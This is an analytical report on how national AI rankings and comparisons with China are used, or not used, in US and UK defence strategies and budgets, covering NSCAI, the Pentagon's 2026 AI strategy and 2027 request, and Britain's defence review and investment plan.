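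China could make much of its progress towards these percentage targets as people replace old phones, because the State Council's examples of smart devices include AI-equipped phones, cars, watches and household appliances. A high percentage would not show that hospitals or factories had reorganised their work around AI. The targets also don't specify where China should rank against other countries.

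In March 2026 China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets economic and social policy until 2030. According to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), it is the first plan since chatbots became popular and the United States and its partners restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The draft encouraged work on AI agents, robots and groups of cooperating machines, and on possible routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. These goals, reported in Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), have no numerical targets.

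Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026) lists broader numerical targets, such as raising the digital economy from 10 to 12.5 per cent of GDP and valuable patents from 12 to more than 22 per 10,000 people. The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan also prioritises AI and uncrewed systems in the armed forces.

The head of China's planning agency, Zheng Shanjie, said in March 2026 that AI-related industries would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, as reported in Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). The State Council had set that figure as a target in 2017. Zheng presented it as a prediction, so Chinese officials also blur targets and predictions.

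### What "lead" would have to mean

Forecasts that China will lead by 2030 have already come true if leading means producing the most influential research. China published 17.8 per cent of the world's AI papers in 2024 and received 20.6 per cent of the citations, compared with 7.6 and 12.6 per cent for the United States. In its March 2026 results, ASPI also ranked China first in most of the technologies it tracks. Citations from within China probably make its lead look larger than it is.

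The case for China is also good if leading means putting AI to work in industry. Wang Yiming, a former deputy director of the Chinese cabinet's research centre, says that China produces as many engineering graduates each year as all developed countries combined. Many of them will install and adapt AI systems rather than invent new ones, a skill that Jeffrey Ding considers decisive. China also has a huge manufacturing sector where it can use and improve robots.

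*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that China also benefits from openness. Most Chinese laboratories let anyone download their models and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products. More people therefore use the models, which helps the developers improve them and attracts still more users. Developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Wide use does not necessarily bring income or military power, though, and American companies can build on Qwen too.

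Electricity could matter more as data centres grow. Rogelberg cites a Goldman Sachs warning that the ageing American power grid could hold back AI, while an investment strategist at another bank, Jefferies, called China "the big winner in this tech war", partly because of its advantage in power generation. Cheap and plentiful power would also let Chinese companies make do with less efficient chips by running more of them, but they would still need to obtain those chips.

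If leading means having the most capable models, the main reason to doubt that China will lead by 2030 is that the United States has far more chips. American AI companies also raise far more private money. Investors funded 1,953 new ones in 2025, more than ten times the number in any other country. The bank JPMorganChase finds the United States ahead in frontier models and advanced computing, and China strong in engineers, energy, hardware supplies and adoption.

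Chinese models were only a few months behind American ones in late 2026 and could overtake them by 2030. But a country that copies or rediscovers each American advance six months later can keep pace for years without moving ahead. A forecast of a Chinese lead in models would need evidence that Chinese companies were reaching new abilities first, or would soon have as much computing power as their American rivals.

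It is also unclear how much the Chinese government wants that kind of lead. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, examined how far China is pursuing AGI rather than the wide adoption of useful but less capable systems. If China mainly wants wide adoption, it could reach its own goal for 2030 while the United States still has the best models, and both governments could claim to be winning.

A lead in military AI depends on adoption as well as research. None of the trend forecasts covers how quickly either country's armed forces are adopting AI, so a planner cannot use 2020, 2025 or 2028 as the date by which China's forces will be stronger.

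## How the numbers reach American defence plans and budgets

National AI rankings have had little visible effect on how much the United States plans to spend on military AI. Officials who ask for the money mostly cite China's general military build-up, progress at American AI companies and lessons from recent wars. A company that sells research data provides the clearest case of using a ranking to argue for more defence spending.

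In theory, a comparison with China leads to a contract in six steps, though in practice steps are often missing or happen in a different order. Researchers publish a measure, such as each country's share of AI papers. Pentagon officials or intelligence agencies use it in a threat assessment, and a senior official declares that American forces have a gap to close. Planners write a requirement, which states what the forces need, and ask Congress for a budget line to pay for it. The Pentagon then signs a contract with a supplier.

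### The 2021 commission's spending recommendations

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which warned in 2021 that China could take the lead in AI within a decade, wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research and development. Marine Corps Times (2021) reported that the Pentagon was then spending about $1.5 billion. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* lists dozens of other requests, including these:

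| Recommendation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pentagon AI research and development | $8bn a year |
| Civilian AI research | $2bn in 2022, doubling each year to $32bn in 2026 |
| A new National Technology Foundation | $1bn in 2022, rising to $20bn in 2026 |
| Grants for chip factories | $15bn in total |
| AI for military logistics | $100m a year |
| Officials responsible for the proper use of AI, and their staff | $21.5m a year |
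| Independent testing of national security AI that could affect Americans | $1.2m a year |

The Pentagon's $8 billion and the final $32 billion for civilian research add up to the $40 billion that the commission's leaders asked for. The commissioners called all their figures initial estimates.

NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* begins its argument for the $8 billion by warning that China and Russia were challenging America's technical superiority. It cites testimony to Congress by General Joseph Dunford, then the country's most senior military officer, who told senators in 2017 that "within five years we will lose our ability to project power". Dunford's date was probably too early, since American forces captured Venezuela's leader and fought Iran in 2026, four years after it had passed. However, neither operation tested whether they could reach Taiwan through Chinese missile fire.

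The commissioners then described a gap that was mostly between the Pentagon and American companies. They found that the department lagged far behind the commercial sector in using AI, and that its budget process had barely changed since 1961. They also cited a 2020 hearing on competition with China, where the defence analyst Andrew Hunter told a House committee that most new investment money had gone to existing production lines and prototypes.

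To support the figure of $8 billion a year, the commission's staff used American budget data to project how widely the Pentagon would adopt AI by 2030 at that level of spending and at $1.5 billion a year. They warned that their spending estimates had "significant, difficult to estimate margins of error". The $8 billion therefore rests on a judgement about how quickly the Pentagon should adopt AI, not on an estimate of Chinese spending or China's place in a ranking.

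The Pentagon did not follow this advice on schedule. Its budget request for 2025 identified $1.8 billion for AI, although the Pentagon may have defined AI spending more narrowly than the commission did. The commission had more success with smaller proposals, and the government fully or partly adopted some recommendations from its four interim reports.

### What the Pentagon reports about China

The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on Chinese military power is the main public assessment of how China's armed forces use AI. The latest edition came out in December 2025 and mostly describes 2024. It says Chinese companies and universities "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American language models, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), but that sentence gives neither a benchmark nor the size of the gap. The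 report predicts that such models will help with hacking, military decisions and propaganda, and notes that military-civil fusion gives the Chinese army a way to obtain them.

The Department of War's assessment of Chinese weapons is much less alarming. Its *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes the AI features advertised with new aircraft and drones at China's main air show as either "aspirational" or "modest". People generally still had to program fixed targets in advance, steer the machines remotely or give them extensive instructions.

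Officials also found that a shortage of advanced chips was holding back China's AI industry. They described five ways around it:

- getting more from weaker chips through better software
- stockpiling, including about 50,000 Nvidia chips held by DeepSeek and its parent company
- buying through shell companies, which Huawei used to obtain about two million chip components from Taiwan
- building a domestic chip industry
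- recruiting foreign experts and copying foreign designs

This is more useful to a defence planner than a national ranking, because it identifies what limits China and what might remove that limit. It supports the claims that Chinese civilian AI is improving and that the army wants to use it, but not the claim that China had better AI weapons than the United States in 2024.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that this edition put less emphasis than recent ones on the challenge from China and more on President Trump's efforts to stabilise relations. In the preface, officials wrote that the United States did not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China". They also wrote that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Planners who believe this forecast have good reason to hurry, whichever country leads in AI research.

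### The January 2026 AI strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* seventeen days after that report came out. The six-page memorandum from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, is dated 9 January and sets the goal of "Military AI Dominance". Hegseth ordered the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. By this he meant redesigning work and tactics as if today's AI had existed when people first created them, instead of adding AI to existing methods.

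Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are supposed to show the rest of the department how to do this:

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat | Bring elite units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Combat | Develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Combat | Improve simulations and connect them more closely to development and operations |
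| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace fixed methods of deterrence with "dynamic pressure", which Hegseth does not explain |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Give three million staff access to leading AI models at every level of secrecy |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | Work out how to build and introduce AI agents for administrative tasks |

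Each project has one accountable leader, who must report progress every month. The department's AI office must also rank a wider group of Pentagon AI projects by speed and impact, and this is the only ranking in the strategy.

Hegseth set these deadlines:

| Deadline | Order |
|---|---|
| Within 7 days of refusing the AI office's request for data | Justify the refusal to a senior official |
| 8 February 2026 (30 days) | List available data, name at least three further AI projects and appoint officials to bring AI into military planning |
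| 10 March (60 days) | Submit plans for hiring and training AI specialists |
| 9 April (90 days) | Set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of AI models |
| 8 July (180 days) | Require contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use" |
| 9 July (six months) | Have intended users demonstrate the seven projects |
| Within 30 days of a new model's public release | Make the model available to the forces |

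The last order is the hardest to meet because armed forces often take years to install new software. Hegseth made the ability to meet it a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

He also ordered officials to remove "blockers", which he said included rules on data sharing, security approval, testing, certification, contracts and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war". Exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding.

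The board cannot waive the 2026 defence authorisation act, so a programme manager may have to slow down to comply with it. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney offers managers a framework for following the memorandum while obeying the act.

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and he may have meant agreement between parts of the department. He presented the comparison as something officials must accept, but estimated neither risk. His statement covers both a chatbot for drafting memos and an AI agent that helps choose targets, although the danger of moving slowly must differ between them.

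The phrase "In the AI arms race" appears in a paragraph about software design. Hegseth wanted the Pentagon to buy systems with interchangeable parts, so that it could replace an outdated component as quickly as a company would. The recommendation makes sense even if no arms race exists, because it also saves money and prevents dependence on one supplier.

### What the strategy assumes about China

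The strategy does not name China. Hegseth wrote only of "adversaries" and "the enemy", and cited no intelligence assessment, ranking or foreign budget. Each of his main claims about the competition is therefore an assertion, though public evidence supports some of them better than others:

- **The United States has advantages in computing, AI models and private capital.** Public data agree, including the large American lead in chips and investment.
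- **It leads its adversaries in bringing AI into its armed forces.** This is plausible, given American use of AI in combat, but nobody has published a comparable count of systems in service.
- **The country that moves fastest will win.** Hegseth assumed this, although it is probably truer of hacking than of logistics.
- **Rivals are close enough for a month's delay to matter.** The Pentagon's own China report gives mixed evidence, since Chinese models were catching up while Chinese AI weapons remained limited.

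Hegseth described military AI as a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. Much of the pressure in this race comes from American companies that release new models faster than the Pentagon can install them, whereas in an ordinary arms race it comes from a rival's weapons.

Other officials described the problem in the same way. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, said that the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. This shortfall does not depend on the state of China's AI industry. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that Michael wanted to correct it with rapid adoption across the whole workforce.

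### The 2027 request

Three months later, the Pentagon asked for $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy. The US Department of War gives a different reason for each part:

| Budget line | Amount | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and defences against them | $53.6bn | Lessons from recent conflicts |
| AI infrastructure | $46bn | The department's chips are scattered, which wastes money |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4bn | Classified |
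| Pace-Setting Projects | $0.5bn | Staying ahead of adversaries |

Only the smallest budget line refers directly to staying ahead of adversaries, and none names a foreign country. The projects at the centre of the AI strategy would get less than 0.5 per cent of the money, though they would also benefit from the new infrastructure. According to DefenseScoop, budget documents describe a network of secure data centres with the latest chips. The $46 billion for this infrastructure is almost six times what the 2021 commission recommended for a year of AI research.

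The previous year's request was more explicit about China. The Department of Defense's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* requested $113.3 billion, partly to "combat China's unprecedented military buildup". The phrase refers to China's forces as a whole, which have grown in ships, missiles and nuclear warheads as well as AI.

Officials talked about the battlefield when they presented the 2027 request. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting chief financial officer, said that "drone warfare is rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", according to DefenseScoop (2026). Ukraine and Russia had shown what cheap drones could do, and officials could point to video of the results, which is much more persuasive than a table of research papers.

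### How Congress responded

The Pentagon wanted most of this money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that by June 2026, senators who write the defence budget already doubted that another such bill would pass. In August, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (Washington Technology, 2026) found that none of the spending bills in Congress included the reconciliation money. The bills therefore left out nearly all of the $54.6 billion requested for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group.

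The senators objected mainly to the method. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they argued that companies would not build new factories on the basis of a single payment. They also noted that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. They named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats, and complained of low munitions stocks and slow purchases of new technology. The dispute over budget procedure has therefore put more military AI funding in doubt than any argument about whether China is ahead.

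The same dispute affects how the forces are organised. Hegseth wants an Autonomous Warfare Command, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has written a bill that would permit a command for robotic and autonomous systems. But *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the money to start Hegseth's command also depends on a reconciliation bill that may not pass.

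### Who supplies the numbers

Digital Science has used its Dimensions database of research papers to argue for more American spending on military AI. *Racing ahead*, by Digital Science's president, Stephen Leicht, compares publications on AI and autonomous vehicles in 2014 and 2024. In 2014 the United States was far ahead and China was a distant third. By 2024 China had more than twice as many publications and citations as the United States.

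Leicht concluded that American decision-makers should assume that China may be better at these technologies, may be investing more and is "currently ahead". Publication counts cannot support all of these claims, and the United States still leads in private investment and in the best models. The article then presents Digital Science as a suitable partner for defence agencies and recommends the company's AI products.

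The company's figures are probably about right despite its commercial interest, since other counts also put China first in AI papers. The problem is the company's argument that, because China publishes more, the Pentagon should buy AI from companies like it. The company also sells publication data, so it has an obvious reason to treat publications as the measure that matters.

Similar interests affected the 2021 commission. Its members included senior executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In 2022 all four companies won places on a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. There is no good evidence that the commission's advice led to that contract, and a commission on AI without anyone from the industry would have known much less about the subject. But the commission called for more spending, and some of its members' employers could expect to receive the money.

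AI contractors also describe AI as a race without citing any ranking. In January 2025 Scale AI, which prepares training data and works for the Pentagon, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war". In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, agreed to supply GenAI.mil. Three weeks later Hegseth gave a speech at SpaceX, another Musk company. According to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, he praised Musk's method of questioning every requirement, deleting the "dumb ones" and accelerating "like hell". The order to install new models within 30 days benefits xAI and its competitors because it gives the Pentagon a reason to keep paying for their latest products.

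Law firms including Greenberg Traurig and Holland & Knight have explained to other suppliers what the Pentagon's new priorities mean for them, the latter in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Think tanks can also depend on government money. The US State Department helped pay for ASPI's research tracker, whose results American officials can cite as independent evidence about China. ASPI also publishes results that suit neither government nor industry, such as America's lead in some fields, so the funding is a reason to check its work rather than dismiss it.

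### Whether rankings change decisions

No public record shows how often a ranking has changed a defence decision, because most of the relevant discussions are secret. But none of the sums in the AI strategy, the 2027 request or the commission's case for $8 billion depends on a national AI ranking.

The timing also suggests that many decisions came before the threat assessments. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in early December 2025 and announced the xAI agreement on 22 December. It released its latest assessment of China the next day, and made GenAI.mil a formal requirement in January by naming it a Pace-Setting Project. Earlier assessments could have influenced the project, but this one could only support decisions already made.

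ASPI's March 2026 update gave machine learning its highest monopoly rating, and the 2027 budget request followed in April. The Pentagon takes more than a year to prepare a budget, so the new rating could hardly have affected the size of the request.

Calls for more spending do not seem to depend on which country is ahead in the rankings. Leicht wanted more spending because China was leading, the commission because China might soon lead, and Hegseth because the United States had a lead to protect.

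Comparisons of military equipment have a better record of influencing defence plans. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator initiative to buy thousands of cheap autonomous systems, and presented it as a response to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. Breaking Defense describes the autonomous warfare group as Replicator's replacement. A comparison with China probably helped to create this programme, but it was a count of weapons and troops, not an AI ranking.

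Rankings could still have an indirect effect. A senator who has read for years that China leads in AI research may be more willing to approve a drone programme, even if nobody mentions research at the hearing. That influence is plausible but almost impossible to separate from the effects of the war in Ukraine, tensions over Taiwan and China's missile tests.

### The case for acting on early indicators

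Defence planners can reasonably justify relying on weak evidence because a new weapon can take a decade to develop. A government that waits until its rival has one in service may spend years without a way to counter it. Research papers, company models and chip purchases are visible earlier, though they are imperfect evidence, like all information about a secretive rival.

How good an indicator has to be depends on the cost of acting. Suppose a programme costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if a rival gained a decisive new capability. If the probability of that is *p*, the programme is worth its cost when:

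*p* × *L* > *C*

If a hypothetical loss would be $200 billion, a $10 billion research programme is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 5 per cent, but a $100 billion weapons programme needs a probability above 50 per cent. If a new count of research papers raises a planner's estimate from 3 to 10 per cent, the new estimate justifies the research programme but not the weapons programme. A planner who already put the probability at 60 per cent would have approved both without the count.

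The planners' argument is therefore strongest for research, intelligence and small trials, which a government can stop if the threat does not appear. It is weaker for spending tens of billions of dollars on drones and data centres. Before spending that much, the Pentagon should have evidence about Chinese units, exercises and working equipment, and its own China report shows that it can collect some.

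## How Britain's ranking is used in its defence policy

Britain ranks third in the world for its number of AI start-ups and for private investment in AI companies since 2013, far behind the United States and China. Ministers, officials and members of Parliament have used this position to argue that AI is a national strength and to warn that the country could fall behind. None of the measures behind the ranking includes military AI, and there is little sign that the ranking has affected the defence budget.

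### What Britain is third in

Defence documents mostly rank Britain by its number of AI companies. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) says Britain had the "3rd highest number of AI companies in the world", but gives no source. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) repeats the claim and cites RAND Europe. *Written evidence submitted by RAND Europe*, by Jouan, Palicka and Black, took it from a 2023 article on Visual Capitalist, a website that publishes charts. The strategy is a year older than that article, so officials must have used an earlier count.

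A later count, in Voronoi's *The US Leads the World in Artificial Intelligence Startups*, gives the United States 5,509 companies, China 1,446 and Britain 727. It covers start-ups that received more than $1.5 million of private investment between 2013 and 2023, so it will include some that have since failed or been sold. Simona Soare, a professor at Lancaster University, told the committee's inquiry that fewer than one in five start-ups lasted four years. Those that raise $1.5 million probably do better.

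Figures for the British AI industry also depend on how companies are counted. Jouan and colleagues reported that 7 per cent of 1,607 specialist AI companies, or about 110, worked on image processing. The House of Commons Defence Committee put the share at 33 per cent, which would be more than 1,200 companies if it applies to all 3,713 in the government's study of the sector. One count may have listed each company under a single field and the other under several. Image processing helps armed forces find targets, so defence planners would want to know which figure to rely on.

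Britain also ranks third for investment. Constable (2025), writing for the consultancy Korn Ferry, put total investment from 2013 to 2024 at $471 billion for the United States, $119 billion for China and $28 billion for Britain. Britain stayed third but fell further behind the United States, whose total was about 17 times Britain's by the end of 2024, up from about 15 times a year earlier on Voronoi's figures. The government has also called Britain the world's third-largest AI market, which could refer to sales, investment or the value of companies.

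Composite indexes give less consistent results. The committee cited one from the consultancy Oxford Insights that put Britain third and one from Tortoise that put it fourth. The law firm Burges Salmon reported that Stanford had ranked Britain third for 2023, but Stanford later revised that to sixth. Research papers offer no better support, since Britain has dropped out of the top five in several of the fields that ASPI tracks.

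| What is counted | Britain's position | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI start-ups with over $1.5m of private investment | 3rd | 2013–2023 | Voronoi |
| Private investment in AI | 3rd | 2013–2024 | Constable |
| Government readiness for AI | 3rd | 2023 | Oxford Insights |
| Composite score | 4th | 2024 | Tortoise |
| Composite score | 3rd, later revised to 6th | 2023 | Stanford |
| Number of supercomputers | 6th | 2022 | Jouan and colleagues |
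| Measured performance of supercomputers | 10th | 2022 | Jouan and colleagues |

### How third place supports two arguments

In the 2022 strategy, the Ministry of Defence called Britain an "AI powerhouse" and promised to support its AI companies as a strategic asset, but wrote that Britain must adapt or "increasingly fall behind our allies and competitors". In January 2025, the Defence Committee similarly found that Britain had many of the right conditions to become a global leader in defence AI, but that the gap with the United States and China was significant. Emma Lewell-Buck, who chaired the inquiry, said that Britain "must move fast to avoid falling behind", according to WiredGov's *Defence Committee* (2025).

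Both arguments can be true, because a country can have excellent universities and still lose their graduates and companies to richer rivals. But a single rank is weak evidence for either, because it doesn't show whether Britain is rising or falling, or whether defence spending would make a difference. Jouan and colleagues offered better evidence of the danger: too few science and engineering graduates, work visas that cost more than their American and German equivalents, and foreign companies buying British ones.

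Defence is also a very small part of the AI industry whose ranking officials quote. Two engineering consultancies, KBR and Frazer-Nash, told the inquiry that Britain's military AI sector was worth about £285 million in 2023. That is less than 2 per cent of the £15.6 billion the ministry had given as the value of the whole AI sector a year earlier. They expected the military part to reach £1.2 billion by 2028, which would require growth of about a third every year. Soare said that Britain had hardly any separate defence AI industry, but that it invested an estimated twice as much in defence AI as France and Germany. That estimate is more useful to a defence planner than any of the third-place rankings, because it compares Britain's military spending with that of similar countries.

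The House of Commons Defence Committee also wrote that the American and Chinese governments each spent more than four times as much on AI as the British government did. The figure comes from Tortoise's 2023 index and covers both civilian and military government spending. It excludes private investment, where the American lead is largest.

The committee concluded that Britain "cannot and should not" try to match the scale of the United States and China, and should specialise instead. It also wanted the ministry to develop its own measures for comparing Britain's defence AI sector with other countries'. Keith Dear, an expert witness, had pointed out that the ministry had no formal way of doing this. Without one, members of Parliament had to rely on a chart website and a news company's index.

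Much of the evidence to the inquiry was about the ministry's failure to act on its own statements. The 2022 strategy gave every part of the armed forces six months to respond with plans for AI, but two and a half years later only the Army had published a full strategy of its own. Jouan and colleagues noted that the ministry's equipment plan for 2022 to 2032 did not mention AI, although it included systems that use it. Dear complained that companies had an incentive to produce "PowerPoint deep" pitches while they waited for funded contracts. This evidence suggests that contracts would have helped Britain's start-ups more than a higher ranking.

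### From the defence review to the investment plan

Two months after the committee published the *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025) on 4 April 2025, the government published its Strategic Defence Review, a ten-year plan for the armed forces. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) describes the review's central aim as making Britain "a leading tech-enabled defence power" by 2035. "Leading" suggests a ranking, but the aim includes no measure for judging in 2035 whether Britain has achieved it.

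The reviewers called Russia "an immediate and pressing threat" and China a "sophisticated and persistent challenge", according to BBC's *Defence plan will ensure UK is ready for war, minister says*. They expected China to keep using espionage and cyber attacks, and to have 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. The House of Lords Library reports that they also thought China was making more use of its economic and technological strength. These concerns depend little on China's rank in AI research.

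The Defence Investment Plan followed in 2026 and allocated £298 billion over four years. In the plan's chapter on AI, the UK Ministry of Defence cited no ranking and did not mention China. It based its argument on the war in Ukraine, where AI had made weapons cheaper and more accurate, and on the review's claim that whoever gets new technology to their forces fastest will win.

| Document | On Britain's position | On China |
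|---|---|---|
| Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Third-highest number of AI companies | "World class in many aspects" of AI, behind the United States |
| Defence Committee report, January 2025 | Third for companies, third and fourth in two indexes | One of two global leaders in AI |
| Strategic Defence Review, June 2025 | Should be a "leading tech-enabled defence power" by 2035 | A "sophisticated and persistent challenge" |
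| Defence Investment Plan, 2026 | No ranking in the AI chapter | Not in the AI chapter; its nuclear expansion appears in the case for Britain's deterrent |

The four programmes listed in the AI chapter will receive £300 million, or about 0.1 per cent of the total:

- **Taskforce RAID (£100 million):** a team that reports directly to the head of the armed forces and works in bursts of six to nine months. Its four subjects are military planning, drone swarms, intelligence analysis, and operating where an enemy is jamming signals.
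- **Project FRONTIER (£100 million):** advanced AI to support decisions across the armed forces, along with preparations for much more capable systems.
- **Land AI C2 (£80 million):** software to help Army commanders decide faster.
- **AI for underwater surveillance (£20 million)**

This understates what Britain will spend on AI, because larger projects, such as the £1.8 billion Digital Targeting Web, also include AI. The "over £5 billion" for autonomous systems is nearly 2 per cent of the total, and about £2.9 billion of it is for the Navy, including £1.1 billion for minehunting machines. The nuclear programme will get £63.6 billion.

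These proportions make more sense for a country that worries about Russian submarines and has an ageing nuclear deterrent to replace than for one whose officials believe they are competing with China for AI leadership.

National strength in AI appears in the plan as an economic argument. Officials checked each investment against five growth criteria agreed with the Treasury, one of which was whether it supported "frontier industries" such as AI. The ministry expects its spending to support nearly 60,000 more jobs in 2029/30 than in 2023/24. Growth and jobs give ministers a reason to fund British AI companies even where a foreign product would serve the armed forces just as well.

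### Ukrainian data for British expertise

Under a 2026 partnership, Ukraine is giving Britain battlefield data in exchange for access to British AI expertise. British forces have not fought an enemy like Russia in decades, so they have few recordings of Russian vehicles under camouflage or of drones under heavy jamming, while Ukraine has many. According to the House of Commons Defence Committee, some Ukrainian drones already use AI to find targets after jamming has cut the link to their pilots.

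The exchange is arguably better evidence of British strength than the number of start-ups, because a country at war has little reason to trade valuable data for expertise it doesn't need. But Ukraine receives £3 billion of British military support a year, so it may have had other reasons to agree.

The battlefield data comes mostly from a land war, so it will help the Army more than the Navy. Both sides in Ukraine change their drones and tactics quickly, so a model trained on last year's recordings may not recognise newer equipment.

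### American technology and the "kill switch"

Britain's partnership with the United States is much older and less equal. Its nuclear submarines carry American missiles bought under a 1963 agreement. The 2026 plan includes more American F-35 jets, upgrades to American patrol aircraft and a share in an American-led missile programme. The AUKUS partners are also developing weapons and sensors for underwater drones.

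American companies are also prominent in British defence AI. Of the five companies that gave oral evidence to the Defence Committee's inquiry into British capacity, three were branches of American companies (Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir), one belonged to Italy's Leonardo, and only Faculty AI was British. Jouan and colleagues warned that the United States, with far more successful start-ups, could "cannibalise" Britain's industry. They gave the example of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for a reported £400 million, more than the four AI programmes in the investment plan will receive in four years.

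Some people in Britain and elsewhere in Europe worry about a "kill switch", a hidden way for the American government or a manufacturer to disable equipment it has sold. The worry grew in March 2025, when the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that the aircraft had such a switch.

Modern aircraft depend on software updates, spare parts and data about enemy radars, so an F-35 without American support would become less useful over weeks or months, even if it had no kill switch. An AI model can stop working much faster if it runs on the supplier's own computers, because the supplier can close the customer's account. The supplier can also restrict how customers use the model, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over Claude showed, and an American company could do the same to the British Army.

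The government's answer is to build more at home. The UK Government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) makes "increased sovereign and asymmetric capabilities" one of its three main components. The investment plan promises a "sovereign" targeting network and a policy of buying British by default in selected industries. The ministry first has to publish a definition of a British company. This could be difficult because the "UK-based" label it already uses could include the British branches of American companies. The ministry reports that "UK-based" firms received 94 per cent of the value of its recent major contracts.

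Complete independence in AI is unrealistic for Britain. Jouan and colleagues pointed out that the Ministry of Defence is the dominant customer for British submarines and can largely dictate what it gets, but is a minor customer for AI. It could not pay for its own frontier model from a budget of £300 million. Working closely with American forces also gives Britain access to better models, and a completely separate British system might be unable to connect to American ones.

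A more affordable choice is to control the parts hardest to replace in a crisis. Britain could own its military data, the secure computers that hold it and the software that connects sensors to weapons, and rent or buy the AI models. If one supplier withdrew, engineers could install another model. They could also keep an open-weight model on British computers as a reserve, since no company can switch off a copy that somebody else runs. The best open-weight models are Chinese, which creates security problems, but some American ones are only about six months behind the frontier and would be good enough for many military tasks.

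### Which strengths to pay for

The main argument for specialising is that extra money would make more difference in one field than across all of them. The Pentagon asked for $46 billion for AI infrastructure in a single year, so doubling Britain's £300 million would barely narrow the gap. The same extra £300 million would be 15 times what the plan provides for AI in underwater surveillance. That field suits Britain because Russian submarines pass close to its coast, its Navy has long experience of tracking them, and NATO allies need the results. A British lead there would also give the United States a reason to keep co-operating.

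The ministry has followed this advice only in part. The large naval share of the drone money fits the advice well. But two of Taskforce RAID's subjects, battle planning and drone swarms, are also Pentagon priorities, and the Pentagon can spend far more on them. British forces may need their own versions to fight alongside American forces, but Britain is unlikely to lead the world in either.

Specialising also has drawbacks. A country that excels only at finding submarines, for example, depends more on its allies, which is uncomfortable when it is unsure whether its main ally will help. Governments are also poor at choosing which technologies to back in a field that changes this fast. Palantir told the Defence Committee's inquiry that the 2022 strategy had classed AI for planning military operations as a technology of the future, and that its use in Ukraine had proved it within 18 months.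 The ministry would choose better if it had the international comparisons that the committee asked for, covering particular military skills instead of AI as a whole.

### Safeguards and ambition

The Ministry of Defence's slogan for military AI is "ambitious, safe, responsible". In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons found in its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that reality had not lived up to this promise, according to Computer Weekly. The government replied in February 2024 that proceeding with caution "mirrors the MoD's approach to AI adoption". Drone Wars, a group that campaigns against armed drones, complained in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) that the reply mostly described what the government had already planned to do.

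The Commons Defence Committee chose not to examine safety and ethics because the Lords had just done so. As a result, it urged the ministry to become "more comfortable with risk-taking" without assessing which risks the ministry should accept. The ministry can afford to take more financial risks, such as buying from unproven suppliers, but that does not justify accepting a greater risk that a targeting system will mistake a civilian car for a military one.

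As safeguards, the Ministry of Defence set up an ethics panel in 2021 and issued detailed rules for dependable AI in 2024, two years after the strategy, according to its *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). In the strategy, officials also argued plausibly that using AI responsibly was the best way to adopt it quickly, because soldiers and suppliers would have more confidence in it.

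The 2026 plan gives the critics some support, however. Taskforce RAID already has special "permissions and operating freedoms" so that it can keep up with the technology, while the UK Ministry of Defence says only that it "will also set out" policy frameworks for dependable and responsible AI. None of the four AI programmes is specifically for testing. Money for testing may be included in each project's budget, but late projects can easily spend it on something else.

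## China's military AI plans and its view of the United States

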